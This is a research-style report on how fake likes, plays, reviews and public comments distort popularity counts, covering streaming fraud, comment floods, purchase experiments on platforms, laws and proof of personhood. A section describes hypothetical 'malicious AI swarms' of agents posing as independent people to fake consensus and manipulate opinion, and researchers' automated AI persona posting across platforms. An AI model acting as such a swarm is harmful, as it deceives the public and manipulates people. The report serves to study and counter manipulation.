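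*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes a similar problem at Optimism, a blockchain project that pays for useful work after people have done it. In the quadratic voting system the paper analyses, each voter's influence on a project is the square root of the votes they give it. Voters can't split their votes among several accounts, but two voters with different favourites can each give half their votes to the other's project. Both projects then get about 41% more support than if each voter had backed only their own favourite.

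Miller and colleagues prove that the original formula overpays, even without a conspiracy, once donors care about one another's benefit. In their example, one project benefits two people, and another benefits one person with many friends who donate out of kindness. As the number of friends grows, the second project's share of the matching pool approaches 100%, although the first project is worth more.

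Something like this seems to have happened at Gitcoin. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who ran funding rounds, and six said that the original formula gave too much to the most popular projects. Several called it a popularity contest. One explained that donors don't have time to read every description, so it matters how many people can recall a project's name. Another said the amount of matching money probably reflected both popularity and good work, which made it hard to interpret.

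Eight interviews are a small sample, and the researchers had designed a replacement for the formula they were asking about. But they avoided interviewing Gitcoin employees, donors and grant recipients, who had more reason to take sides. Even catching every fake would not resolve the complaint, because a well-known project can collect more small donations than a better one without breaking any rules.

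### How fake plays earn royalties

Music streaming services usually pay royalties from a shared pool, in proportion to plays. If the pool for one month is $1 million and subscribers play 100 million songs, each play earns one cent. If someone adds a million fake plays, the $1 million is split across 101 million plays, so each earns about 0.99 cents. The fake plays earn about $9,900 that would have gone to other musicians.

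The loss is hard for any one musician to notice. A musician with 100,000 genuine plays gets $990 instead of $1,000. Listeners notice nothing, because the bots don't need to change what anyone chooses to hear. The law firm Venable (2026) considers streaming services especially vulnerable because they pool the money and divide it by usage.

Michael Smith, from North Carolina, ran a streaming fraud scheme from 2017 to 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. He used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and automated programs to play them billions of times. According to Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, he had up to 10,000 bot accounts running at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties.

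WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million fake plays in a single month of 2023. If all 10,000 accounts were running that month, each played about 270 songs a day. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, those plays come to only about 400 per song, which could look unremarkable. The same total spread over ten songs would have made each one look like a hit. AI was useful to Smith mostly because it gave him enough songs to spread the plays over.

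Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. On 6 October a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months. The US Department of Justice, which reported the sentence in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), describes the case as the first criminal case it has brought over AI-assisted streaming fraud. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years.

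The case is much stronger evidence of misdirected money than anything available for startups or job applicants. The services paid for each play they counted, so there is no need to infer whether the fake plays influenced a decision.

### Deezer's figures

The French streaming service Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures on AI-generated music and fake plays. In January 2025 it was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (Music Business Worldwide, *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of all new tracks (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

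AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, but the company classed up to 85% of those plays as fraudulent in 2025. The share for all music on the service was 8%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. When Deezer detects fraudulent plays, it leaves them out of its royalty calculations.

Together, these figures imply that most fake plays are not for AI-generated music, so a service that removed every AI track could still have most of its fraud. If AI tracks get 3% of plays and 85% of those are fake, fake plays of AI tracks make up about 2.6% of all plays, or about a third of the 8% that are fraudulent. If AI tracks get 1% of plays, they make up about a tenth of fraudulent plays.

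The 85% figure may also be higher than it would be elsewhere. Deezer doesn't recommend AI tracks or include them in its own playlists. A Deezer researcher told Michigan Public (2025) that the company had removed them to see how many people chose to play them anyway. This reduces genuine plays, so fakes make up a larger share of the total. On the other hand, the figure excludes any fake plays that Deezer failed to detect. Deezer also sells its AI-detection technology to other companies, so it benefits when people worry about AI music.

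*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026, about 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a playlist isn't much, but it means a service can't treat every play of an AI track as fake.

*Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer has also announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months.

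### Paying from each listener's own subscription

Another approach is to change the formula. Under user-centric payment, the service divides each subscriber's money only among the musicians that this subscriber played.

Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, of which $7 goes to royalties. At one cent a play, a bot account that plays 8,000 songs a month earns its owner $80 from a shared pool. Under user-centric payment, the account can earn at most the $7 from its own subscription, however many songs it plays, so the owner loses at least $3 a month on each account.

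This doesn't stop someone who uses stolen accounts, because the real subscriber is paying. If a thief makes a stolen account play as many songs as its owner does, half of the owner's $7 goes to the thief. Free accounts are also a problem, because advertisers fund the royalties.

User-centric payment also moves money between honest musicians. A subscriber would contribute 70 cents per song if they played ten songs a month, but only 0.7 cents if they played 1,000. Musicians whose fans play music all day would earn less than they do now, and those with occasional listeners would earn more. A service therefore has to decide which payment method is fairer, as well as which is harder to cheat.

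Some social media platforms also pay people according to the engagement they attract. X began sharing advertising revenue with popular posters in 2023, and later based the payments on engagement from its paying subscribers. This has some of the advantage of user-centric payment, because a bot's likes earn the poster nothing unless the bot has a paid subscription. It also has the same weakness as quadratic funding, because real subscribers can agree to reply to one another's posts.

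### Comments on proposed rules

Governments often invite the public to comment on proposed rules. Journalists report the number of comments, and officials may take it as a measure of public opinion, although no formula converts it into a decision.

The best-known case of fake comments is from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and one college student used software to submit more than 7 million against it. The fakes on the two sides partly offset each other, but the total did not reliably show how many people cared.

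The industry campaign used the names of real people who hadn't agreed to the messages, so looking only for invented people would have missed it. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) oversimplifies when it describes these comments as largely the work of a bot farm.

More recent campaigns have used AI. In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Its proposals usually attract only a handful of comments, but this time it received tens of thousands of emails. More than 20,000 of the messages against the fees came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5.

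The agency's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. This is too little evidence to support the headline of GovTech's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Even if the five had been a random sample, the share of senders who didn't know about their messages could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The board had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such fees in court, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost.

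It isn't clear how the campaign used AI. As with product reviews, it matters whether the people named had agreed to the messages, not who chose the words. Advocates have asked California's attorney general to investigate. CiviClick faces similar allegations in North Carolina, and CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general* (2026) reports that officials there heard from constituents who denied writing to them.

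In August 2026, Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed US rule on retirement savings and found that some were in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026).

### A count that anyone could type in

Until September 2026, people could inflate the number of comments on Regulations.gov, the website that most US federal agencies use, without a bot. Anyone who attached a file to their comment could say that it represented several people and enter any number up to 999,999, which the site added to the total.

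Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested the loophole on a proposal about public land, and the comment count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. They also looked at a proposed rule on how the federal government awards grants, which news outlets had said drew about 500,000 comments. The site showed 496,606, but the agency had posted only 164,654. In a random sample of 300 proposals, the number of comments shown as received mostly matched the number posted. One exception was a maintenance order for a single model of aircraft, with 656,575 comments supposedly received and four posted.

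A gap isn't proof of cheating, because an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency may post one copy of a letter that thousands of people sent. The government has now removed the question from the form, but Marcum and Haddad found that it hadn't corrected the old totals.

Reading the comments on the grants rule was more informative than counting them. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed about 51,000 comments and found that 94% opposed the rule. Only about one in eight of the opposing comments came from form-letter campaigns, compared with nearly nine in ten of the supportive ones. The opposition was real and large, even though the number in the headlines was about three times too high.

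### How officials weigh numbers against arguments

US law requires federal agencies to consider the content of public comments, but not the number they receive. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in government, say that a high total can distract from the few comments with information that would improve a rule. Under this approach, agencies should count 10,000 copies of the same argument as one argument.

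The number of comments may still have some influence. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from a study of mass comment campaigns, found that agencies were more likely to address concerns about fairness between groups when more people raised them. This doesn't prove that the number made the difference. *Chapter 2 Public Pressure*, from the same study, found that organisations mobilise nearly all comments as part of wider lobbying, so an agency may be responding to the lobbying. A local board with elected members, like the one in California, may also care more about numbers than a federal agency does.

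Agencies could once group form letters easily because the wording was identical. CiviClick instead advertises AI help with writing custom letters. If 20,000 people send the same argument, each in different words, staff have to work out that it is one argument, and the letters are more likely to look as if 20,000 people wrote them independently. Posted comments on proposed rules also rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, according to Marcum and Paine. In October 2026, a federal advisory body asked for views on how agencies should process such comments.

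### Where popularity enters ordinary grantmaking

Most grantmakers ask for proposals and have staff or outside experts read them, rather than using a formula. Popularity can still affect the decision when applicants mention their downloads, stars or citations as evidence that people use their work, or when a reviewer gives a familiar name the benefit of the doubt. A busy funder might also use these counts to decide which proposals to read carefully.

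There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. The academics Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed about citations described how they evaluate candidates, not grant proposals. DORA's advice against journal-based measures suggests its drafters thought some funders relied on them, but doesn't show how much those measures affected funding decisions. As with hiring, an experiment with matched applications could show how much the counts matter.

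Cheating is less reliable when people read the proposals, but it could still be profitable. Suppose 1,000 bought stars cost $100 and raise an applicant's chance of winning a $50,000 grant from 10% to 11%. The stars would be worth $500 on average, even though they would make no difference 99 times out of 100. But the applicant can't predict their effect, whereas someone attacking a matching formula roughly can. A reviewer who doubts the stars can also contact the software's users, as investors do.

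Some organizations share out money by counting partly because reading is expensive. If three reviewers each spend an hour on each of 200 proposals, at $50 an hour, the reading costs $30,000. That is a minor expense for a foundation with $10 million to give away, but it is 30% of a $100,000 matching pool.

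## How is fake engagement sold, and how well do platforms and laws stop it?

Sellers openly offer fake likes, comments and views. In the best recent test, these cost about a quarter of a cent each, and on six of the seven platforms tested, most were still there a month later. Platforms remove more fakes than they used to. The US, the UK and the EU have laws against parts of the trade, but there is little sign so far that these laws have reduced it.

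### Who sells it

Most buyers go to a reseller panel, a website that lists likes, followers, views and comments for many platforms at fixed prices. The panel may not control any accounts itself, since small vendors often resell what bigger ones supply. Account farms create accounts in bulk, and some build up a history on each one before selling it. The farms depend on phone verification services, which run banks of thousands of SIM cards to receive the codes that most platforms text to a phone number before opening an account.

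Exchange groups need hardly any of this. In some, such as engagement pods on LinkedIn, members like, star or review one another's work. In others, such as the Facebook groups that recruited reviewers for Amazon sellers, members review products in return for a refund. The accounts belong to real people, so measures against fake accounts mostly miss them.

Sellers of fake engagement operate quite openly, as NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, noted in an early study. The larger sellers now take bulk orders and have customer support. Some advertise accounts that have passed an identity check. For example, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts with a "real-name verified" category.

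### What a fake account costs

Nearly every fake account starts with a verification code sent by text message, so the price of a code is a rough guide to how hard it is to create fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in Science, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks this price daily for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, but only $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules.

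Prices also vary between platforms, though less than between countries. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 for Amazon, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. On Telegram and WhatsApp, other users can see which country an account's phone number comes from, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. A fake Facebook account can be registered with a number from whichever country is cheapest. Strict SIM rules in Japan therefore do little to protect Japanese Facebook users from accounts registered in Russia.

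The same difference appeared before 61 national elections. In the 30 days before the vote, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while the team found no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram. The researchers think influence campaigns were buying local numbers. The pattern suggests this but doesn't prove it, because prices can also rise when supply shrinks, for instance if platforms get stricter before a vote.

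List prices can understate the cost of a fake account, because many verification codes don't work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one big provider and over 90% with another. Much of the gap comes from virtual phone numbers, which are cheap but which platforms have learned to recognise. If a buyer pays for every attempt, a 21% success rate means each working account costs nearly five times the list price.

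Even so, the account is a small part of the price of a like, because sellers reuse accounts. A ten-cent account that gives 100 likes before the platform removes it adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each like. Sellers can also use one SIM card to open accounts on hundreds of platforms.

### Buying 100,000 fake actions

The best evidence on how platforms respond comes from purchase experiments, in which researchers buy fake engagement and track what happens to it. NATO StratCom COE has run six such experiments since 2019. In the latest, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026) set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms between September and November 2025, published 126 non-political posts, and bought engagement from ten sellers.

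The researchers paid €252 and received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, as well as followers. They identified 30,011 accounts behind this activity. The report gives the same cost for a separate test with adverts, which may be a copying error. But it also records ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers totalling about $230, so €252 is at least roughly right.

Four weeks later the team checked how much of the engagement was left, and a week after that, how many of the accounts.

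| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83% in the report's text, 68% in its table |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024 and the highest rate in the series. This is an unweighted average of seven widely varying rates. Without VKontakte, it would be 43%, still more than three times the 2024 figure.

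The last column matters more to anyone reading a popularity count. VKontakte deleted almost all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and shares in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts but none of the engagement. Across the six platforms the team tested in both years, the average share of fake engagement left after four weeks fell from 89% in 2024 to 67–69% in 2025, depending on which TikTok figure is right. That is progress, but much less than a reader would infer from the account figures alone.

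Removal on this scale also adds little to a buyer's costs. If 43% of purchases survive, as on X, each surviving like costs 2.3 times its list price, or a little over half a cent at the experiment's average price. Many buyers don't need their likes to last a month, since a few days in a ranking may be enough.

Sellers also took longer to deliver fake engagement, filling about 76.5% of orders within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues read slow delivery as a sign that platforms are catching more fakes, though sellers may also be spacing out deliveries to make the engagement look natural.

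Five weeks after the purchase, the team reported a sample of the accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. X removed only 2.5%. If the sample came from accounts that were still active, that low rate is weaker evidence of poor enforcement, because X had already removed 82% of the accounts and the rest were presumably the hardest to recognise. TikTok, the only company that agreed to discuss the results, removed the fake activity from the posts that the team showed it but not from the others.

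The platform scores depend partly on which sellers the researchers used. Ten other sellers might have produced a different ranking, given how much the Cambridge team's success rate varied between providers.

### Adverts and sellers' income

The researchers also bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, set one up on X, and spent €130 on campaigns that brought 206,234 views and 200 likes. The platforms showed the posts to users, so these likes did not come from the sellers. Each like cost 65 cents, about 260 times the average price of a bought action in the main experiment. The posts were AI-generated and perhaps not very likeable, but the price gap suggests why people buy likes instead of trying to earn them.

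The team then bought comments for the adverts. Instagram showed more than three times as many as the team had ordered, X about a quarter and YouTube about a fifth. Facebook showed under 1%, and TikTok none. TikTok had the best result for comments on adverts but the worst for removing accounts, so a platform that does well in one test may not do well in another.

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could trace only four of the ten payments to a seller, because payment services had mixed the others with other customers' money. One address, apparently belonging to a Russian seller, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments since September 2023, and another seller's address had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments. These figures are minimums, since sellers can use many addresses. If the Russian seller's customers paid the same prices as the researchers, $265,000 would have bought roughly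 100 million likes, views, comments and shares.

Those customers seem to have mostly commercial aims. The accounts that supplied the researchers' fake engagement also promoted products and cryptocurrency scams. A growing minority of their posts were political, including some that praised China's military.

### What language models changed

Most of what the panels sell is likes, follows, stars, plays and views. These contain no text, so language models don't make them any cheaper.

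To produce fake comments, reviews and whole personas, a human-run operation would need to pay people to write the text and remember what each persona had said before. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues instead connected a chatbot and an image generator to a publishing tool. After the initial setup, the system wrote, illustrated and published posts as the same invented character on all the platforms they tested. For €10, they could generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos.

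The team also included an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection. Cyabra found that older bots mostly posted on their own pages and interacted with one another, whereas newer ones write short, relevant comments beneath posts by journalists and influencers, where real people will see them. In a sample of 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, it judged 22% to be fake. As with other detectors, the accuracy of that figure depends on an unknown error rate.

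Accounts, phone numbers and devices still cost money. A language model can write 1,000 different reviews for very little, but posting them as 1,000 people takes 1,000 accounts. At ten cents each, the verification codes for those accounts cost about $100. On sites that accept reviews only from buyers, whoever posts the reviews must also pay for 1,000 purchases.

Varied text also doesn't hide which accounts act together. StarScout found groups of GitHub accounts by their shared stars, without analyzing their text. Sellers keep prices low by using each account for many customers, and that reuse exposes the accounts. A seller who used every account once would be much harder to catch but would have to charge at least the price of an account for each like.

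### The warning about AI swarms

Some researchers expect AI to cause worse problems than cheaper fake comments. The best-known statement of this worry is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these agents.

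They argue mainly that a swarm looks like a crowd of independent people but is a single source. Agents could join several unconnected communities, express the same opinion in each community's style, and like one another's posts, so that the opinion seems to have support everywhere. The agents could also test thousands of versions of a message and keep those that work.

Schroeder and colleagues predict that if AI-written posts flood people's feeds, both users and ranking systems may fall back on follower numbers, verification badges and existing fame to decide whom to trust. Follower numbers are among the cheapest things to fake, so this shift would make buying them more worthwhile.

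In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge and AI supplies volume.

Others doubt that more and better propaganda would change many minds. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that, on the available evidence, fears about AI and elections are overblown. The swarm paper itself includes supporting evidence from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that the campaign depended on human labour, which limited how much it could produce and how quickly it could learn. They predict, perhaps rightly, that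 AI will relax those limits.

The doubts about persuasion apply less to popularity counts. Changing someone's vote is hard, but in an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, a single false up-vote raised comments' ratings. Buyers don't need a swarm for this, because simple bots already deliver votes for a fraction of a cent each.

### Making accounts harder to open

Platforms can also try to stop fake accounts at registration. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested this by using software to open accounts. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately, and the software failed on VKontakte because users can only register through its app. TikTok and YouTube let the software register without solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell humans from machines). X and Instagram usually required a CAPTCHA, but paid services solve them.

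VKontakte, Bluesky and Facebook all resisted automated registration and had the three highest prices for ready-made fake accounts, at about 72, 12 and 9 cents respectively. TikTok and YouTube accounts cost about 7 cents, and X and Instagram accounts about 1 cent. This is consistent with harder registration raising prices, but seven platforms are too few to be sure, and CAPTCHAs hadn't made accounts expensive on X and Instagram. Harder registration also puts off honest newcomers and doesn't affect accounts that already exist. Bluesky blocked the automated accounts but left all the bought engagement in place.

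Charging for verification is a stronger kind of friction. If a platform counted only likes from accounts that pay $3 a month, the subscription would add $3 to a seller's cost per like if each account served one customer a month, but only three cents if each served 100. A fee therefore works well only if the platform also catches accounts that like too many unrelated things. A fee also excludes people who can't or won't pay, and a badge that anyone can buy may lead users to believe the platform checked the account holder's identity when it didn't. Checks that tie an account to a real person raise separate problems of privacy and access, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that criminals can hijack verified accounts.

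### Labels, hidden counts and discounts

Labels inform users about an account without removing it. X began showing accounts' countries in late 2025. The Cambridge researchers favour such labels but note that many of the vendors they studied sell ways around them. Rules that require bots to identify themselves are similarly weak because only honest operators comply. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms label posts that are highly likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them, but they warn that swarms could file false reports to get their opponents labelled.

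A more basic problem is that labels on accounts don't show up in counts. Someone who sees 2,000 likes on a post doesn't look up the 2,000 accounts, so the labels don't help unless the platform also adjusts the total or breaks it down.

Hiding a count prevents people from following it. Instagram has let users hide like counts since 2021, and YouTube stopped showing dislike totals the same year, after finding in a test that hiding them reduced coordinated attacks. In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, success was less unequal and less arbitrary when visitors couldn't see the download counts. But a platform can still use hidden counts in its rankings, which leaves a reason to buy likes, and outsiders can't check hidden counts for suspicious patterns.

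A platform could instead delay showing the count. This protects the first few votes, which have the most influence, and gives the platform time to remove fake engagement. The benefit depends on how much it removes before the count appears. By StratCom's figures, a four-week delay would have kept 57% of the bought engagement out of the displayed totals on X, and none of it on Bluesky. A month would be too short on Amazon, where fake reviews lasted more than 100 days on average before deletion.

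The most promising option may be to give suspect accounts less weight. A platform that is 60% sure an account is fake can count each of its likes as 0.4 of a like, instead of banning the account or counting its likes in full. Wrongly suspected users then lose a little influence instead of their accounts, and sellers can't easily tell which of their accounts have stopped working. Schroeder and colleagues recommend discounting synthetic engagement in both rankings and payments, and Deezer already does so for royalties. Few of the fake star campaigns on GitHub reached its Trending page, which is also encouraging, though nobody outside GitHub knows exactly why. The drawback of this approach is that the discounts are secret, so outsiders can't check them.

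### What platforms gain from fakes

Platforms have mixed incentives to remove fakes. Advertisers want to reach real people, and users leave sites that are full of spam, but fake accounts also inflate the activity figures that drive revenue. Schroeder and colleagues argue that users can't punish a platform for bots they don't notice, and expect platforms to keep fakes at a tolerable level rather than eliminate them. Similarly, Gandhi and colleagues find that Amazon has little short-term incentive to delete fake reviews.

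Companies that want credit for fighting fakes usually publish the number they have removed. This number is a poor measure of how many fakes exist, and it can rise without users being any better off. Suppose sellers keep 10,000 fake accounts active on a site, and each lasts 60 days before the site removes it, so the site removes about 5,000 a month. If the site gets twice as fast and the sellers replace every account they lose, it will remove 10,000 a month while users still face 10,000 fakes. The benefit of faster removal is that sellers have to pay for 5,000 more accounts a month, which costs them $500 at ten cents each, but the removal total doesn't show this cost.

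A purchase experiment avoids this problem because the researchers know how many fakes they bought. Platforms could commission such tests and publish the results. They don't currently report on the same things. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that Meta published removals for Facebook but not for Instagram, and that X had released no new report during the period the study covered.

Schroeder and colleagues want regulators to require audited figures on bot traffic, and suggest that platforms that don't comply could lose access to advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that governments could use these powers against platforms they dislike.

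### What the laws prohibit

The laws differ mainly in whether they target the people who buy and sell fakes or the platforms that display them.

| Law | What it does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since October 2024 | Bans buying, selling and writing fake reviews, and buying or selling fake followers, views and similar indicators for commercial use | $53,088 per violation |
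| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, consumer rules in force since April 2025 | Bans writing or commissioning fake reviews, and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024 | Requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from manipulation of their services, including by fake accounts and bots | 6% of worldwide turnover |

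The FTC rule is the only one of the three that mentions fake followers. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the rule also prohibits rewards conditional on a review being positive or negative, undisclosed reviews by managers and employees, supposedly independent review sites that a company controls, and the use of threats to suppress bad reviews. A star rating without text counts as a review. The rule doesn't make websites responsible for fake reviews they merely host, whereas the UK act requires them to take action.

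Since 2022, an EU consumer law has banned traders from buying likes to promote products, as part of a prohibition on false reviews and misleading "social endorsements". The Digital Services Act contains no such ban.

### Enforcement so far

US regulators could act against sellers even before the 2024 rule. In 2019 the owner of Devumi, which sold fake followers and likes, settled with the FTC under an order for $2.5 million, most of which the agency suspended. The new rule makes it easier to fine people who knowingly break it.

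The FTC first publicly used its Consumer Reviews Rule over a year after the rule took effect. In December 2025 it sent ten companies warning letters, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In spring 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. Nelson Mullins' *Seeing Stars* reports that the FTC accused the company of rewarding customers for five-star reviews, having employees write fake ones, and inventing social media profiles to praise the product.

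In May 2026 the US Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes allegations that the company posed as local repair firms but employed no technicians, that staff and their relatives posted five-star reviews for firms that didn't exist, and that the company bought other reviews. The FTC alleges thousands of fake listings and says the false reviews diluted one-star ratings from real customers.

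All of these actions concern businesses that promoted themselves, and the two cases also involved other serious deception. None was against a panel that sells followers or likes. The FTC has also retreated on AI writing tools. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software included a tool for generating customer reviews. DLA Piper (2025) calls such a cancellation exceptionally rare.

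A $53,088 penalty will deter a seller who expects to make $100 from a fake review, and cares only about money, if the chance of having to pay it is above about one in 530. The chance was probably well below that in the rule's first year and a half, which saw ten letters and two cases. A study by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found about 1,500 products with recruited reviewers on Amazon alone.

In 2025, Google and Amazon promised the UK's competition regulator that they would do more about fake reviews. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that it catches inflating their ratings. The promises came out of an investigation that began in 2021 under older law, so they aren't evidence that the new act works.

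In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of its three complaints was that X's blue check mark misleads users, because anyone can pay for one without X meaningfully checking who they are. The others concerned X's advertising records and researchers' access to data. The fine doesn't punish X for hosting fake engagement, but it may help outsiders learn more about fake engagement on the platform.

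### Have the laws had any effect?

The StratCom team bought its likes and followers about a year after the FTC rule took effect and well over a year after the Digital Services Act fully applied. Ten sellers took the orders without difficulty, so the laws haven't closed the market. The market might be larger without these laws, but nobody has measured that.

Platforms got better at removing fake engagement between 2024 and 2025. Legal pressure in Europe could be a reason, but something else must explain at least the improvement at VKontakte, over which EU regulators have little power. VKontakte reduced its share of surviving fake engagement by more than YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or X did.

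Rules about phone numbers may have more effect than rules about likes, because nearly all fake accounts need a number. The Cambridge team reports that in April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to legislate against SIM farms, and suggests using the index to see whether British prices rise once the ban takes effect. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, though vendors based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

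## Can proof of personhood restore the count?

Proof of personhood lets someone show a website that a real and unique human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who it is. It can make large Sybil attacks much more expensive. But it can't stop real people from selling their likes, and the best-known system has signed up too few people for a large site to count only their votes.

### Why someone has to vouch for accounts

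A site can't reliably tell on its own whether two accounts belong to the same party. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that doing so requires a trusted authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. The paper is about computers that share storage and processing, but the argument also applies to accounts that vote.

Without an authority, a site can only set each account a task that one party couldn't do twice. Suppose the task is a puzzle that takes a cheap phone one minute. Someone with a server 1,000 times as fast can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass as 1,000 phones. If the site tests accounts at different times, even one cheap phone can take the tests for many accounts, one after another.

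Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one person from getting many accounts. If a newcomer needs five vouches, an attacker who gets five accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If 1,000 honest members each test newcomers whenever it suits them, one person with one phone can also get 200 accounts by presenting a different identity to each group of five members.

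To avoid these problems, everyone would need nearly the same resources, all the tests would have to happen at once, and the number of vouches required would have to exceed the number of attackers. Douceur considers these conditions impractical for any large system. The alternative is an authority, and many systems rely on one without acknowledging it. For instance, a site that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers one person can get, but in many countries a verification code costs only a few cents.

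Appointing an authority isn't enough either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for doing so. The designs below are attempts to provide such a method.

### What a system can certify

A system may certify that a human is present, that the human is unique (they haven't registered before), or that the human is a particular named person. A popularity count needs uniqueness. Presence isn't enough, because one person can solve CAPTCHAs for 500 accounts. Names are unnecessary, because someone choosing a package doesn't need to know the names of the people who starred it.

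Products often combine these claims, so a "verified human" badge can be hard to interpret. World ID, the best-known system, offers three levels of checking: a selfie, a government document or an iris scan. *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) reports that each company using World ID decides which level to require. A selfie gives little assurance that someone hasn't registered before. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that World's badge on Zoom calls is meant to show that a participant is human and is who they claim to be, which is more than a vote count would need.

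### How the main designs work

World ID comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. To get the highest level of verification, a person visits a device called an Orb, which checks that a living person is in front of it, photographs their irises and converts the patterns into an iris code. The system compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, the person's phone gets a credential that it can use on other sites without sending the code.

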